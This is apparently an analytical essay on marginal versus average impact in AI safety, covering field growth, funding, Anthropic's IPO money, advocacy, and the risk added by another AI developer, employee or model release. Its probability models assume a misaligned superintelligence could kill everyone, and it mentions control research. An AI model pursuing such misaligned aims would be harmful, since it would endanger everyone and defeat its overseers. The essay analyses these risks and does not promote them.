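Most of the people who wrote these papers are not in McAleese's technical headcount, so the number of papers per head doesn't measure the average researcher's productivity. That ratio rose nearly eightfold, from 0.16 in 2022 to 1.24 in 2025. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the specialist field, and their work is now part of the baseline for judging what a new specialist adds.

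They have also spread unevenly across topics. Over all eight years, 657 papers are on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and nine are on control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims. These counts understate the work on control, because much safety work appears in reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. Still, a newcomer to interpretability has far more people whose work they might duplicate.

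### Three meanings of "the value of growing the field"

People who discuss the value of growth may mean the average member's output, the output of the last person admitted, or the effect of newcomers on everyone else. One of these can rise while another falls.

Suppose 1,000 researchers produce one unit each, and a programme brings in 100 more who were just good enough to get in and produce 0.4 units each. Total output rises from 1,000 to 1,040. Someone who forecast the gain from the average would have expected 100 more units, two and a half times the actual gain. The average also falls from 1 to about 0.95, so someone who tracks only the average might think the field is in decline, even though none of the original researchers is producing less.

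Newcomers also affect other people's output. If each one takes up 5 per cent of the time of a senior researcher who would otherwise produce three units a year, that reduces the senior researcher's output by 0.15 units and leaves a net gain of 0.25. If supervision takes 15 per cent, the reduction is 0.45 units, and the newcomer lowers the field's total output despite doing useful work. But one newcomer in a hundred might find a method that makes all 1,000 colleagues 3 per cent more productive. That would add 30 units, or an average of 0.3 per newcomer, which makes the net effect positive even with the heavier supervision.

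In a smaller field of 100 researchers, the discovery would yield only three units, because the benefit of a widely useful idea grows with the number of people who can use it. A newcomer's own output, however, tends to shrink as the field fills up. An estimate based only on newcomers' own papers would leave out both the benefit of their ideas to other researchers and the supervision.

Some people in the effective altruism movement have roughly estimated how total impact grows with resources. One who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours used to assume that tripling inputs, such as advising calls, would double the output, measured in career changes weighted by impact. The charity's limited data seemed to fit this assumption. The same person recalled that leaders of the movement who answered older surveys typically expected ten times the resources to bring three times the impact. These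 guesses correspond to elasticities of 0.63 and 0.48, so the next unit of resources would be worth roughly half to two thirds as much as the average unit.

On this view, returns diminish mainly because the best opportunities are taken first, and the ability of the recruits matters less. If that is right, a programme can't avoid diminishing returns by keeping its admission standards high.

### Who gets pushed out

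A newcomer's effect also depends on whose place they take. Suppose an organisation can fund six projects, and the candidates are worth 10, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. It funds the first six, which total 38 units and average 6.3. If a new researcher then proposes a project worth 8, the organisation funds it instead of the project worth 3. The total rises to 43, so the newcomer adds 5 units.

The newcomer's project displaces only the project at the funding bar, which is worth 3, so the newcomer adds 8 minus 3, or 5. Crediting the newcomer with the whole project gives 8, which ignores the displaced project. Subtracting the average project gives 1.7, and subtracting the nearest rival, worth 7, gives 1, but neither figure subtracts the value of the project that actually loses its place. For the same reason, a newcomer whose project is worth 3.5 gets funded and adds half a unit, however good the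 organisation's average project is.

All this assumes that the researcher who loses out stops work. If another funder picks up the project worth 3, it may displace a weaker project there, and so on until the weakest funded project in the field loses its funding. If that project is worth 1 unit, the newcomer has added 7.

The same list also gives the value of extra funding. Without the newcomer, paying for a seventh project adds 2 units, while the newcomer adds 5 without the extra money. Together they add 8, because the extra money pays for the project that the newcomer would have displaced. Any estimate of a researcher's value therefore depends on an assumption about funding, just as the value of a grant depends on the assumed supply of projects.

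This matters most for training programmes. A programme that divides its spending by the number of its graduates now in the field gets an average cost per researcher. Sophie Kim, in *stop donating to ai safety research*, says that MATS, a research fellowship, received nearly $40 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. If a $40 million programme trained 800 people and 400 of them went into safety work, it would report a cost of $100,000 per researcher.

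Perhaps 150 of the 400 would have entered the field anyway, in which case the programme caused 250 entries, at $160,000 each. If 200 of those 250 took jobs that another qualified applicant would have filled, the field has grown by only 50 people, at $800,000 each. That figure overstates the cost, because the programme also put a better person in each of the 200 jobs. If each of them produces a quarter of a researcher's output more than the other applicant would have, the improvement is worth another 50 researchers, and the cost per researcher gained is $400,000, four times the reported figure.

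These numbers are invented, and the correction could be much smaller. If employers create posts whenever good applicants turn up, few people get displaced. A funder should therefore ask the programme for evidence of how many suitable applicants the employers turned away and whether they would otherwise have left the posts empty.

A decision to expand should use another figure, the cost per entrant for the extra places. The next 100 places will go to applicants whom the programme now rejects. If a quarter of them enter the field instead of half, and a place still costs $50,000, the cost per entrant doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 before any of the other corrections. But the programme has already paid for its offices and selection process, so extra places may cost less. If they cost $30,000 each, the cost per entrant is $120,000, which is close to the old average.

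### The Anthropic money

The amount of money in the field may soon change a great deal. Anthropic, which has many employees with ties to effective altruism, went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reworked a TechCrunch estimate and put the charitable commitments tied to the company's shares at about $144 billion on 23 November, down from $156 billion four days earlier, when the share price was higher.

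About half of this, $74 billion, is in a Public Benefit Fund that the company owns. The rest consists of shares that employees have pledged and the company's match, which is as high as three to one for longer-serving staff. The seven founders have separately promised 80 per cent of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. According to the prospectus, these promises are voluntary and revocable.

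Very little of this money can be given out yet. The fund has announced no timetable, and the founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until next spring. Charities for causes from global health to animal welfare also hope for some of the money, and nobody knows what share will reach AI safety. Even one per cent of $144 billion, spread over ten years, would come to $144 million a year. That would be a substantial addition to the hundreds of millions of dollars that, by Kim's account, the research organisations now receive. Ten per cent would come to $1.44 billion a year, which is more than they receive now.

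Some donors concluded well before the flotation that they should give early. A donor with $200,000 might expect others to give her favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If she gives everything now instead of splitting it evenly, she moves $100,000 from next year to this one, which raises this year's budget by 9 per cent and cuts next year's by 1 per cent. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar does about ten times as much good this year as next year.

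The tenfold advantage of giving early depends on the $10 million arriving. If the chance of that is only 50%, and the other donors will otherwise give $1 million again, a dollar next year is worth on average 0.55 of a dollar now, so giving early is still better, but less than twice as good. Large funders can narrow the gap further by spending more of their reserves before the new money arrives, and if they foresaw it well, they will already have done so.

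The argument is stronger for charities that can use early money to prepare, for example by hiring managers, because this makes the later money more useful. It is weaker for groups that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support. Kim expects the new money to go overwhelmingly to technical work. An advocacy group that will have the same budget next year as this year has no influx of money to prepare for, though it may well be a good place to give in either year.

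### Is research well funded and advocacy starved?

Kim thinks so, and advises donors to switch. She argues that grantmakers already struggle to spend the money they have for research, while the largest AI safety group that is free to lobby spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of that year. Kim found three grants for policy work among 158 that Coefficient Giving made from its AI fund in 2025. A commenter pointed out at least five more, each above $1 million, and Kim conceded that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method. But she believed that all five had gone to charities, which can do only a little lobbying under US law. Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, also considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

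These figures are all totals, and a small total implies a valuable next dollar only if returns diminish from the start. Lobbying may instead have a threshold. A group with $310,000 might need several million before it changes a single vote in Congress. Another $100,000 would then do nothing, while $10 million would do a great deal. Or briefing a handful of legislators well might be enough. Kim cites the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to certain countries. It passed the Senate but died in negotiations after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it. This suggests that lobbying can decide a bill, but we can't tell from it how much the bill's supporters would have had to spend to win.

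The totals also go out of date quickly. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about 130 times the $310,000.

A commenter on Kim's post, in Britain and with five or six years' lobbying experience, had found only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in the previous six to twelve months. This is a single anecdote, but if it is typical, funding another advocacy job would let a group hire an experienced person straight away, while another applicant would add almost nothing. Another commenter argued that advocacy charities are also short of money because most big funders avoid them, so the shortage may have more to do with advocacy than with a group's legal form.

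Tax also matters for American donors, who can deduct gifts to charities but not gifts to lobbying groups. In Kim's example, a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. The first 0.5 per cent of income, $25,000, earns no deduction, and the rest saves tax at 35 per cent, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. If the donor gave that $658,750 to a lobbying group instead, the group would have to do at least 1.52 times as much good per dollar for the gift to do more good. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction, so the two kinds of gift cost the same.

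### Underfunded fields with little use for the next dollar

McAleese compares AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which by a rough estimate employed 3,000 researchers, and thinks a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The comparison is fairly arbitrary, since McAleese also mentions the Apollo programme, which involved 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which involved one. But suppose AI safety does need 3,000 technical researchers and has 600. The field would then be badly underfunded, yet the next research dollar could still do very little.

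When something other than money is scarce, a small grant may achieve little even if a larger programme could achieve a lot. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise five beginners and already does. A grant for one more beginner's salary would then pay for someone nobody has time to train. But a programme that spent its first two years training researchers to supervise, and only then hired beginners, might repay its cost many times over. A donor who funded one salary as a test would not discover this.

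Conversely, a field may have more money than it can use and still contain places where a small gift would do a lot, because large funders are reluctant or unable to give much there. Most private foundations cannot give much to groups that lobby, and other large funders worry about their reputations. As Kim says, giving those funders the next billion dollars probably wouldn't fix the shortage. Individual donors face neither obstacle, so the field's total budget is nearly irrelevant to them.

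### A hundred people at once

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published an essay proposing legislation for AI developers and describing steps the company was taking voluntarily (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One of these steps was a transfer of staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that dozens had already moved in recent months. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the transfer of the 100 as a plan.

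*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's staff at more than 5,000, so the 100 people are about 2 per cent of its workforce. They are a much larger addition relative to the safety field. At 21 per cent annual growth, McAleese's count of 604 technical researchers would rise by about 127 in a year, so one company's decision comes close to a year's growth. The comparison is loose because some of the 100 will work on security and misuse filters, which McAleese's count covers only in part.

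For the field as a whole, it hardly matters that the 100 people arrive together. If each doubling of the field lowers risk by one point, going from 604 people to 704 lowers it by 0.22 points, and multiplying the next person's effect by 100 gives 0.24. But much of the work concerns Anthropic's own models and the security of its own computers, and there the relevant baseline is Anthropic's safety staff. McAleese estimated that the technical part of that staff was 40 people in 2025, which some readers thought too low. Going from 40 to 140 is 1.8 doublings, while multiplying the next person's effect by 100 gives 3.6, twice as much.

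Other jobs gain more from each extra person as the team grows, because a few people can't do them at all. Deutscher mentions that Anthropic is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code to make its models harder to steal. An attacker needs only one way in, so replacing a tenth of the components may give much less than a tenth of the protection. A large team that finishes the job could be worth more than the sum of what each member would have added alone.

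The transfer also differs from ordinary growth because the people who move know the company's systems, need less supervision than a hundred graduates would, and leave jobs in which they were making the models more capable. If Anthropic leaves those jobs empty, the transfer slows capabilities work as well as adding to safety work. If it hires replacements within a few months, most of the slowdown disappears, and the replacements may come from the same pool of engineers that safety teams recruit from.

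### When AI does the research

Donors may soon have to compare funding another researcher with funding software. Amodei writes that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another, and expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If safety research is one of those domains, the value of an additional human researcher depends on what work remains for people to do.

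AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, might substitute for human researchers. If they do the work of 5,400 researchers alongside 600 humans, the field has in effect 6,000 members. Under the doubling rule, the next human to join then adds a tenth of what they would have added without the agents, even though the field's total output is higher.

But an agent that runs experiments well may still be bad at choosing which ones are worth running. If good judgement stays scarce, agents make the people who have it more valuable. Suppose agents produce 10,000 proposals a year, of which one in 50 is good, and an expert can assess 100 a year. With 60 experts, 4,000 proposals go unread. One more expert would find two good proposals a year. Working alone, that person might have had one good idea every two years, so the agents make them four times as useful. This lasts until there are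 enough experts to read every proposal, which takes 100, or until a model can assess the proposals instead.

Agents are likely to do best on well-defined experiments with a clear score to improve, which are also what beginners usually start on. They could therefore replace some beginners and make the next beginner less valuable than before, while making the next experienced researcher more valuable. This is a problem for training programmes, since people presumably acquire judgement by spending some years on the simpler work. The people running a programme might decide to close it if they looked only at what its graduates produce in their first year. A few years later, the field would then have too few people able to judge what the agents produce.

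Agents also let donors fund research by paying for computing, without having to find a beginner or someone to supervise the beginner. Research could therefore become short of money again, even if grantmakers now have trouble spending it. How much the extra computing helps depends on whether experts have time to read the results. When 60 experts already have 4,000 unread proposals, paying for another thousand adds nothing.

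## How much risk does one more AI company, or one more employee, add?

Many of the people who worry most about AI have founded AI companies or gone to work for them. Whether this helps depends on the marginal effect, which is how the risk would change without the extra company or employee. People often estimate this with one of two shortcuts. Some divide the total risk by the number of companies, so that each of three developers adds a third of it, but this gives the average effect. Others assume, without working it out, that the marginal effect is zero because somebody else would build the technology anyway.

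### Three developers

A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a model in which both shortcuts give wrong answers. Three developers are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human and powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and a 10 per cent chance of having aligned its system by then. All three are equally likely to come first. If the first system is aligned, it prevents dangerous systems from appearing later, and otherwise everyone dies.

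With n developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent of that:

risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Someone succeeds | Risk | Newest developer adds | Average per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72.0% | 72.0 points | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 0.6 | 22.5 |

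The third developer adds about a tenth of the average, so dividing the total risk by three overstates its effect about tenfold. The 2.9 percentage points it adds still amount to 230 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

The marginal effect is also a poor guide to what would happen if several developers withdrew. Each of the three can truthfully say that its withdrawal alone would lower the risk by only 2.9 points. If two withdrew, the risk would fall by 17.3 points, three times the sum of their separate effects. If all three withdrew, it would fall by 89.3 points.

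The marginal effect is much smaller than the average because each developer has an 80 per cent chance of success, so somebody would very likely build superintelligence with or without the third developer. If each had only a 1 per cent chance, the third would add 0.88 percentage points of risk and the average would be 0.89, so dividing the total risk by three would give nearly the right marginal effect. The chance of alignment doesn't affect the ratio. Raising it from 10 to 99 per cent makes both effects much smaller, but the third developer still adds a tenth of the average.

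### What else an entrant changes

In the commenter's model, the third developer is no more careful than the other two and doesn't affect how they behave. The figures below are based on looser assumptions and are illustrations, not estimates. With three developers, the risk is 99.2 per cent times the chance that the winner's system is misaligned.

| Effect of the third developer's entry | Risk | Change from two developers |
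|---|---|---|
| No effect on alignment | 89.3% | +2.9 points |
| Everyone's chance of alignment falls to 5% | 94.2% | +7.8 |
| The entrant has a 40% chance, rivals stay at 10% | 79.4% | −7.0 |
| The entrant has a 40% chance, rivals fall to 5% | 82.7% | −3.7 |
| The entrant has a 20% chance, rivals fall to 5% | 89.3% | +2.9 |
| Everyone's chance rises to 15% | 84.3% | −2.1 |

An entrant with a 40 per cent chance of alignment lowers the risk because it will sometimes win a race that a less careful company would have won. The break-even chance is about 19 per cent, nearly twice its rivals' 10 per cent, because a new entrant also makes it more likely that somebody builds superintelligence at all. An entrant that is no better than its rivals can still break even if its presence raises every company's chance from 10 per cent to 12.9 per cent.

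In this example, a careful company's entry lowers the risk slightly even if it makes rivals so reckless that their chance of alignment drops to zero, as long as the company keeps its own 40 per cent chance. If competition halves the company's chance as well as theirs, its entry raises the risk.

That is because the rivals had so little chance of alignment to lose. Suppose instead that they start with a 50 per cent chance and the entrant has an 80 per cent chance. The risk with two developers is then 48 per cent, and the entrant lowers it by 8.3 percentage points if the rivals' chances stay the same. The gain disappears if competition lowers their chances to about 37 per cent. Someone who thinks the existing companies have a decent chance should therefore worry more about racing than someone who thinks they will almost certainly fail.

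The developers also use similar methods, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that present methods can't produce superintelligence, and that otherwise each developer has an eight-in-nine chance of building it. Each still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the third adds only 0.9 points. Their success at alignment may be correlated too, because the problem may be easy enough for everyone or too hard for anyone. An entrant can have a 40 per cent chance of solving it when its rivals have 10 only if there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the problem is too hard for them but not for a more careful company.

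The result depends even more on the assumption that the first system decides everything. If any misaligned superintelligence can cause a disaster, no matter who builds it or when, two developers with the original chances bring the risk to 92.2 per cent. A third developer with a 40 per cent chance of alignment then adds 3.8 percentage points instead of removing 7. Even a perfectly careful company, which would add no risk, could reduce it only by changing what the others did or by building an AI that could defend against theirs.

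Finally, an entrant can affect the chance that developers agree to wait until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Suppose that two developers have a 30 per cent chance of reaching such an agreement, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent. The overall risk with two developers is then 63.5 per cent. If adding a third developer lowers the chance of an agreement to 20 per cent, even the entrant with a 40 per cent chance of alignment raises the risk by 2 percentage points. If that entrant instead argues for an agreement and raises the chance of one to 40 per cent, it lowers the risk by 11.9 percentage points.

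### The case for a safety-minded company

The usual example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. This is the argument for the entrant with the 40 per cent chance, and it holds only if Anthropic is much more likely than its rivals to get alignment right.

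Amodei puts more weight on influence. By "Race to the Top" he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He concludes that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than "if we didn't exist". That is the right comparison for a company's marginal effect, but his evidence is his own recollection and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

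Anthropic's 2023 policy tying safety measures to its models' capabilities is an easier case to check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within about a year. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), an advice page from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats this as a probable case of influence. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was promoting such policies at the time, so the other companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example. In that case, Anthropic's contribution is the difference its example made to how soon they acted and how much they promised.

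Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and works at Anthropic, gave a fuller account in a July 2025 interview, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife is Anthropic's president, and he says he isn't neutral. He thinks a competitive company can make safety measures easy enough for others to adopt, pressure rivals by recruiting people who want to work somewhere responsible, and inform the public about what its models do. He mentions training methods that began as alignment research and spread through the industry. Critics reply that these methods spread because they made the products more useful. If so, other companies had commercial reasons to develop them anyway, and Anthropic's marginal contribution is smaller than the methods' total value.

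Access to the models is a stronger argument. Researchers inside a company may have better models, more computing power and more information than they could get elsewhere, and they can study problems before a system is released. Outsiders benefit only if the company publishes the results or gives them access.

Governments also listen to leading companies. Anthropic committed this autumn to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his account, but it doesn't show that the accord would have been different without Anthropic.

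### The case against

The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always answers "No" to the question of whether to work at a frontier company. It argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

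Nobody has measured the acceleration well. In an online exchange in 2023, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Someone replied that releasing a product some months early need not bring the decisive systems forward by as much, since research would have continued in the meantime. Both may be right, because they were discussing different quantities. The critic was mostly estimating the effect on release dates, but the model's input is the effect on how much safety work gets done before superintelligence arrives.

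Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's competition now has only a small effect on the speed of the AI race. He told 80,000 Hours that if the company dropped out, rivals who don't believe in the risks would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this was less true in 2019 or 2021, when there were few companies and their leaders were more anxious about AI. Karnofsky agreed that it was less true then, but doubted that the slowdown would have been huge. The decisions to found a company and to keep it going therefore have different baselines. Anthropic's entry may have made the race considerably faster even if its exit today would hardly slow it, because leaving wouldn't undo the investment and competition it has already stimulated.

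Competition can also lower the careful company's own standards, which in the model matters more than its effect on bad rivals. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Such pressure could cut a 40 per cent chance of alignment to 20. Nine months later, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). So competition has not stopped Anthropic from accepting some delay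 for safety, but a six-week delay is little evidence of whether it would give up its place at the front.

Others object that Anthropic's reputation earns it undeserved trust. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of retreating from safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation, and advises employees to treat the company like any other in the race. If lawmakers accept weaker rules because a trusted company supports them, the harm extends to every developer's models, so comparing Anthropic's models with its rivals' would miss it.

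The two sides also disagree about how far care can reduce the risks. Amodei believes the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably also take an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a careful company will rarely succeed where a careless one would fail, and Anthropic's effect on the chance of an agreement matters more than its skill. Lifland wants an early pause partly to signal seriousness to China, while Amodei calls pausing infeasible and undesirable.

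### Working inside

The founders of an AI company need to estimate the whole company's effect on risk, but an applicant needs to estimate the effect of taking a particular job. If Anthropic's existence changes the risk by 7 points and it has 5,000 staff, the average effect is 0.0014 points per employee. But some jobs at a company can raise the risk while others lower it. Suppose that 4,500 people work on making and selling better models and add 2 units of risk each, while 500 work on safety and remove 10 each. The company adds 4,000 units in total, or 0.8 per employee, yet someone who joins the safety staff and does as well as the others removes 10.

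The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to weigh this question in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help design the character of Anthropic's models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence given what people know today.

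He first estimates the marginal effect of the company as a whole by imagining the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without it. He warns that this comparison can mislead unless one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they would be running strong safety teams at other companies or in government, removing Anthropic looks less harmful. He believes the company is good for the world on balance, but is less sure than he'd like to be.

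Carlsmith then says that this doesn't settle his own choice. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so the institution's average effect can stand in for the employee's. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, and he knows safety researchers who he thinks are doing good work at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. His choice therefore depends on the effect he himself would have in this role.

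The effect of one more employee could be small even if Anthropic does a great deal of good. Carlsmith concedes that most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He takes the job at Anthropic partly because he expects the content of the instructions to matter in ways nobody has foreseen, and partly because his background suits it.

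Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Under the doubling rule, the next safety researcher adds four times as much to a team of 10 as to a team of 40, if the two companies' models matter equally and both companies would listen to the researcher. He thinks his own kind of work will go notably better at Anthropic, and accepts that he is adding to the concentration of talent there.

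One commenter thought Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative: campaigning for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and its competitors. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about what he could do elsewhere, but he chose not to explain that part of his thinking. Readers therefore can't check the comparison that matters most to the decision, since taking a job that removes 10 units of risk is a mistake for someone who could remove 15 in another job.

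### Jobs that someone else would take

Applicants sometimes argue that a harmful job does no harm if someone else would have done it anyway. Suppose a job consists of speeding up AI development, and that the successful applicant would do 1.2 units of this work a year and the runner-up 1 unit. There are at least three possibilities:

- The runner-up would have taken the job and now leaves the industry. Accepting it adds 0.2 units.
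- The runner-up goes to another AI company and takes a post that would have stayed empty. The industry has gained a worker, so accepting the job adds 1.2 units.
- The company had no suitable runner-up and would have left the post empty. Accepting again adds 1.2 units.

If these have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the expected addition is 0.7 units, a little under 60 per cent of what the applicant does.

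80,000 Hours rejects the excuse in its advice, last substantially revised in August 2024. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant will do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It also argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so more work gets done when another person joins. Both are good reasons to think the effect isn't zero. But the charity also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, though in the example the result is either 0.2 or 1.2 depending on replaceability. Making a rough guess at how hard the post is to fill seems better than leaving replaceability out. The charity adds that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself even if somebody else would do it, and that case doesn't depend on any estimate of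 replaceability.

The same reasoning reduces the credit a person gets for taking a good job, as it did for the training programme whose graduates took posts that others would have filled. The charity says that safety, governance and security roles can be very hard to fill, which makes a good candidate less replaceable. Character matters as well as skill, because two people who do the same amount of research may act quite differently when they see something dangerous.

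Its advice mostly concerns the marginal effect of one kind of job. It recommends considering jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, even at a company that makes things worse overall. For most other jobs, including work on larger models, sales, fundraising and human resources, it advises people to stay away unless they trust the company enough to feel "awesome" about it as a force for good. It therefore judges those jobs by the effect of the whole company. This is sensible for fundraisers, because the money they raise pays for everything the company does.

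The charity also quotes an anonymous adviser who defends taking a job in capabilities research for what one learns there. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more researcher is an increase of only 1/6,000. The adviser expects the later benefits to safety to be much larger, but hasn't yet compared the two, because 1/6,000 is a share of the workforce, not a measure of harm. If the AI these companies are aiming at is ten years away and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, one more researcher brings it forward by about 15 hours. If only 500 people do the work that matters and the newcomer joins them, the AI arrives about a week sooner. The newcomer would then have to judge whether their later safety work is worth more than a week of everyone else's safety work.

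The adviser notes that the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as whole companies or funders. 80,000 Hours is wary of it even for individuals, since people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't claim that such reasoning is always wrong.

### Many refusals at once

Replaceability depends on how many people refuse. Suppose a company has 100 jobs and has turned away 30 other candidates who could do the work. If one of the 100 employees refuses, the company hires from the 30 and loses almost nothing. If 60 refuse, it hires all 30 and the other 30 jobs stay empty. Each refusal then leaves half a job empty on average, although each of the 60, considering only their own refusal, would have estimated its effect at about zero.

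Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone in the world who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown, but thinks the loss of safety-minded people inside the companies would make the overall result bad. He believes staying away ten years ago would have slowed AI more, but that people would have done little with the extra time. He gives no numbers, but he is estimating the effect of a large change, which is what a movement needs to know when deciding what to advise all its members. Someone who expects safety-minded people to have little influence inside the companies could accept his forecast of the slowdown and still favour staying away.

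Some philosophers think that if people who reason alike tend to choose alike, even a single applicant should consider the large change their choices would make together. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but doesn't think it obliges Anthropic to shut down, because some competitors intend to keep going whatever anyone else does. Karnofsky likewise sees little or no correlation between his choice and those of competitors. This is a good answer about rival companies, but it is less convincing about other safety-minded applicants, who read the same essays and careers advice and whose choices may well be correlated.

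Employees can also act together without resigning. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at these companies that they have influence that "may disappear soon", and reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. Employees showed their collective power most clearly in autumn 2023, in a dispute that had little to do with safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. The following spring, several senior members of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team did leave, citing a lack of support, and the company dissolved the team.

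## Can a company judge its models by the risk they add?

An AI company has to decide whether to release each new model and with what safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that prevents theft of the model. The model's absolute risk is the total risk of harm involving it. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, such as the risk if people had only the tools they already use.

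Suppose that two in every 100 people with bad intentions and some scientific training could complete a dangerous laboratory project using textbooks and a search engine, and that three in 100 could with a new model's help. Releasing the model adds one success per 100 attempts, which researchers call its uplift. Withholding it would prevent only that one success, because the other two people didn't need the model.

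Absolute risk is also hard to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little evidence to learn from. A comparison is less sensitive to flaws in a test. If the test of the laboratory project was too easy and doubled both success rates, the true rates are 1 and 1.5 in 100, and the model still raises the success rate by half. But that comparison doesn't show whether 1.5 in 100 is tolerable.

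### Choosing a baseline

Regulators in other industries have long used comparisons of this kind. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. In AI, the idea became more popular with a 2024 paper in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much open foundation models, which anyone can download and run, added to the risk from existing technology. They concluded that the research at the time was insufficient to tell.

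A company can choose among several baselines, and the result can depend on which one it chooses. In the invented figures below, 8 per cent of attempts at the laboratory project succeed with the new model.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | The new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 6 points |
| The company's previous model | 5% | 3 points |
| A competitor's model | 7% | 1 point |
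| Help from a human expert | 20% | −12 points |

In a 2025 workshop paper, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out the AI models already in use, from a post-AI baseline, which includes them. In the table, the tools of 2021 are a pre-AI baseline and the competitor's model is a post-AI one. If the competitor's model will stay available and people with bad intentions would use it, one point is the right estimate of the risk this release adds. A government that wants to know how much risk AI as a whole has added needs the six-point figure.

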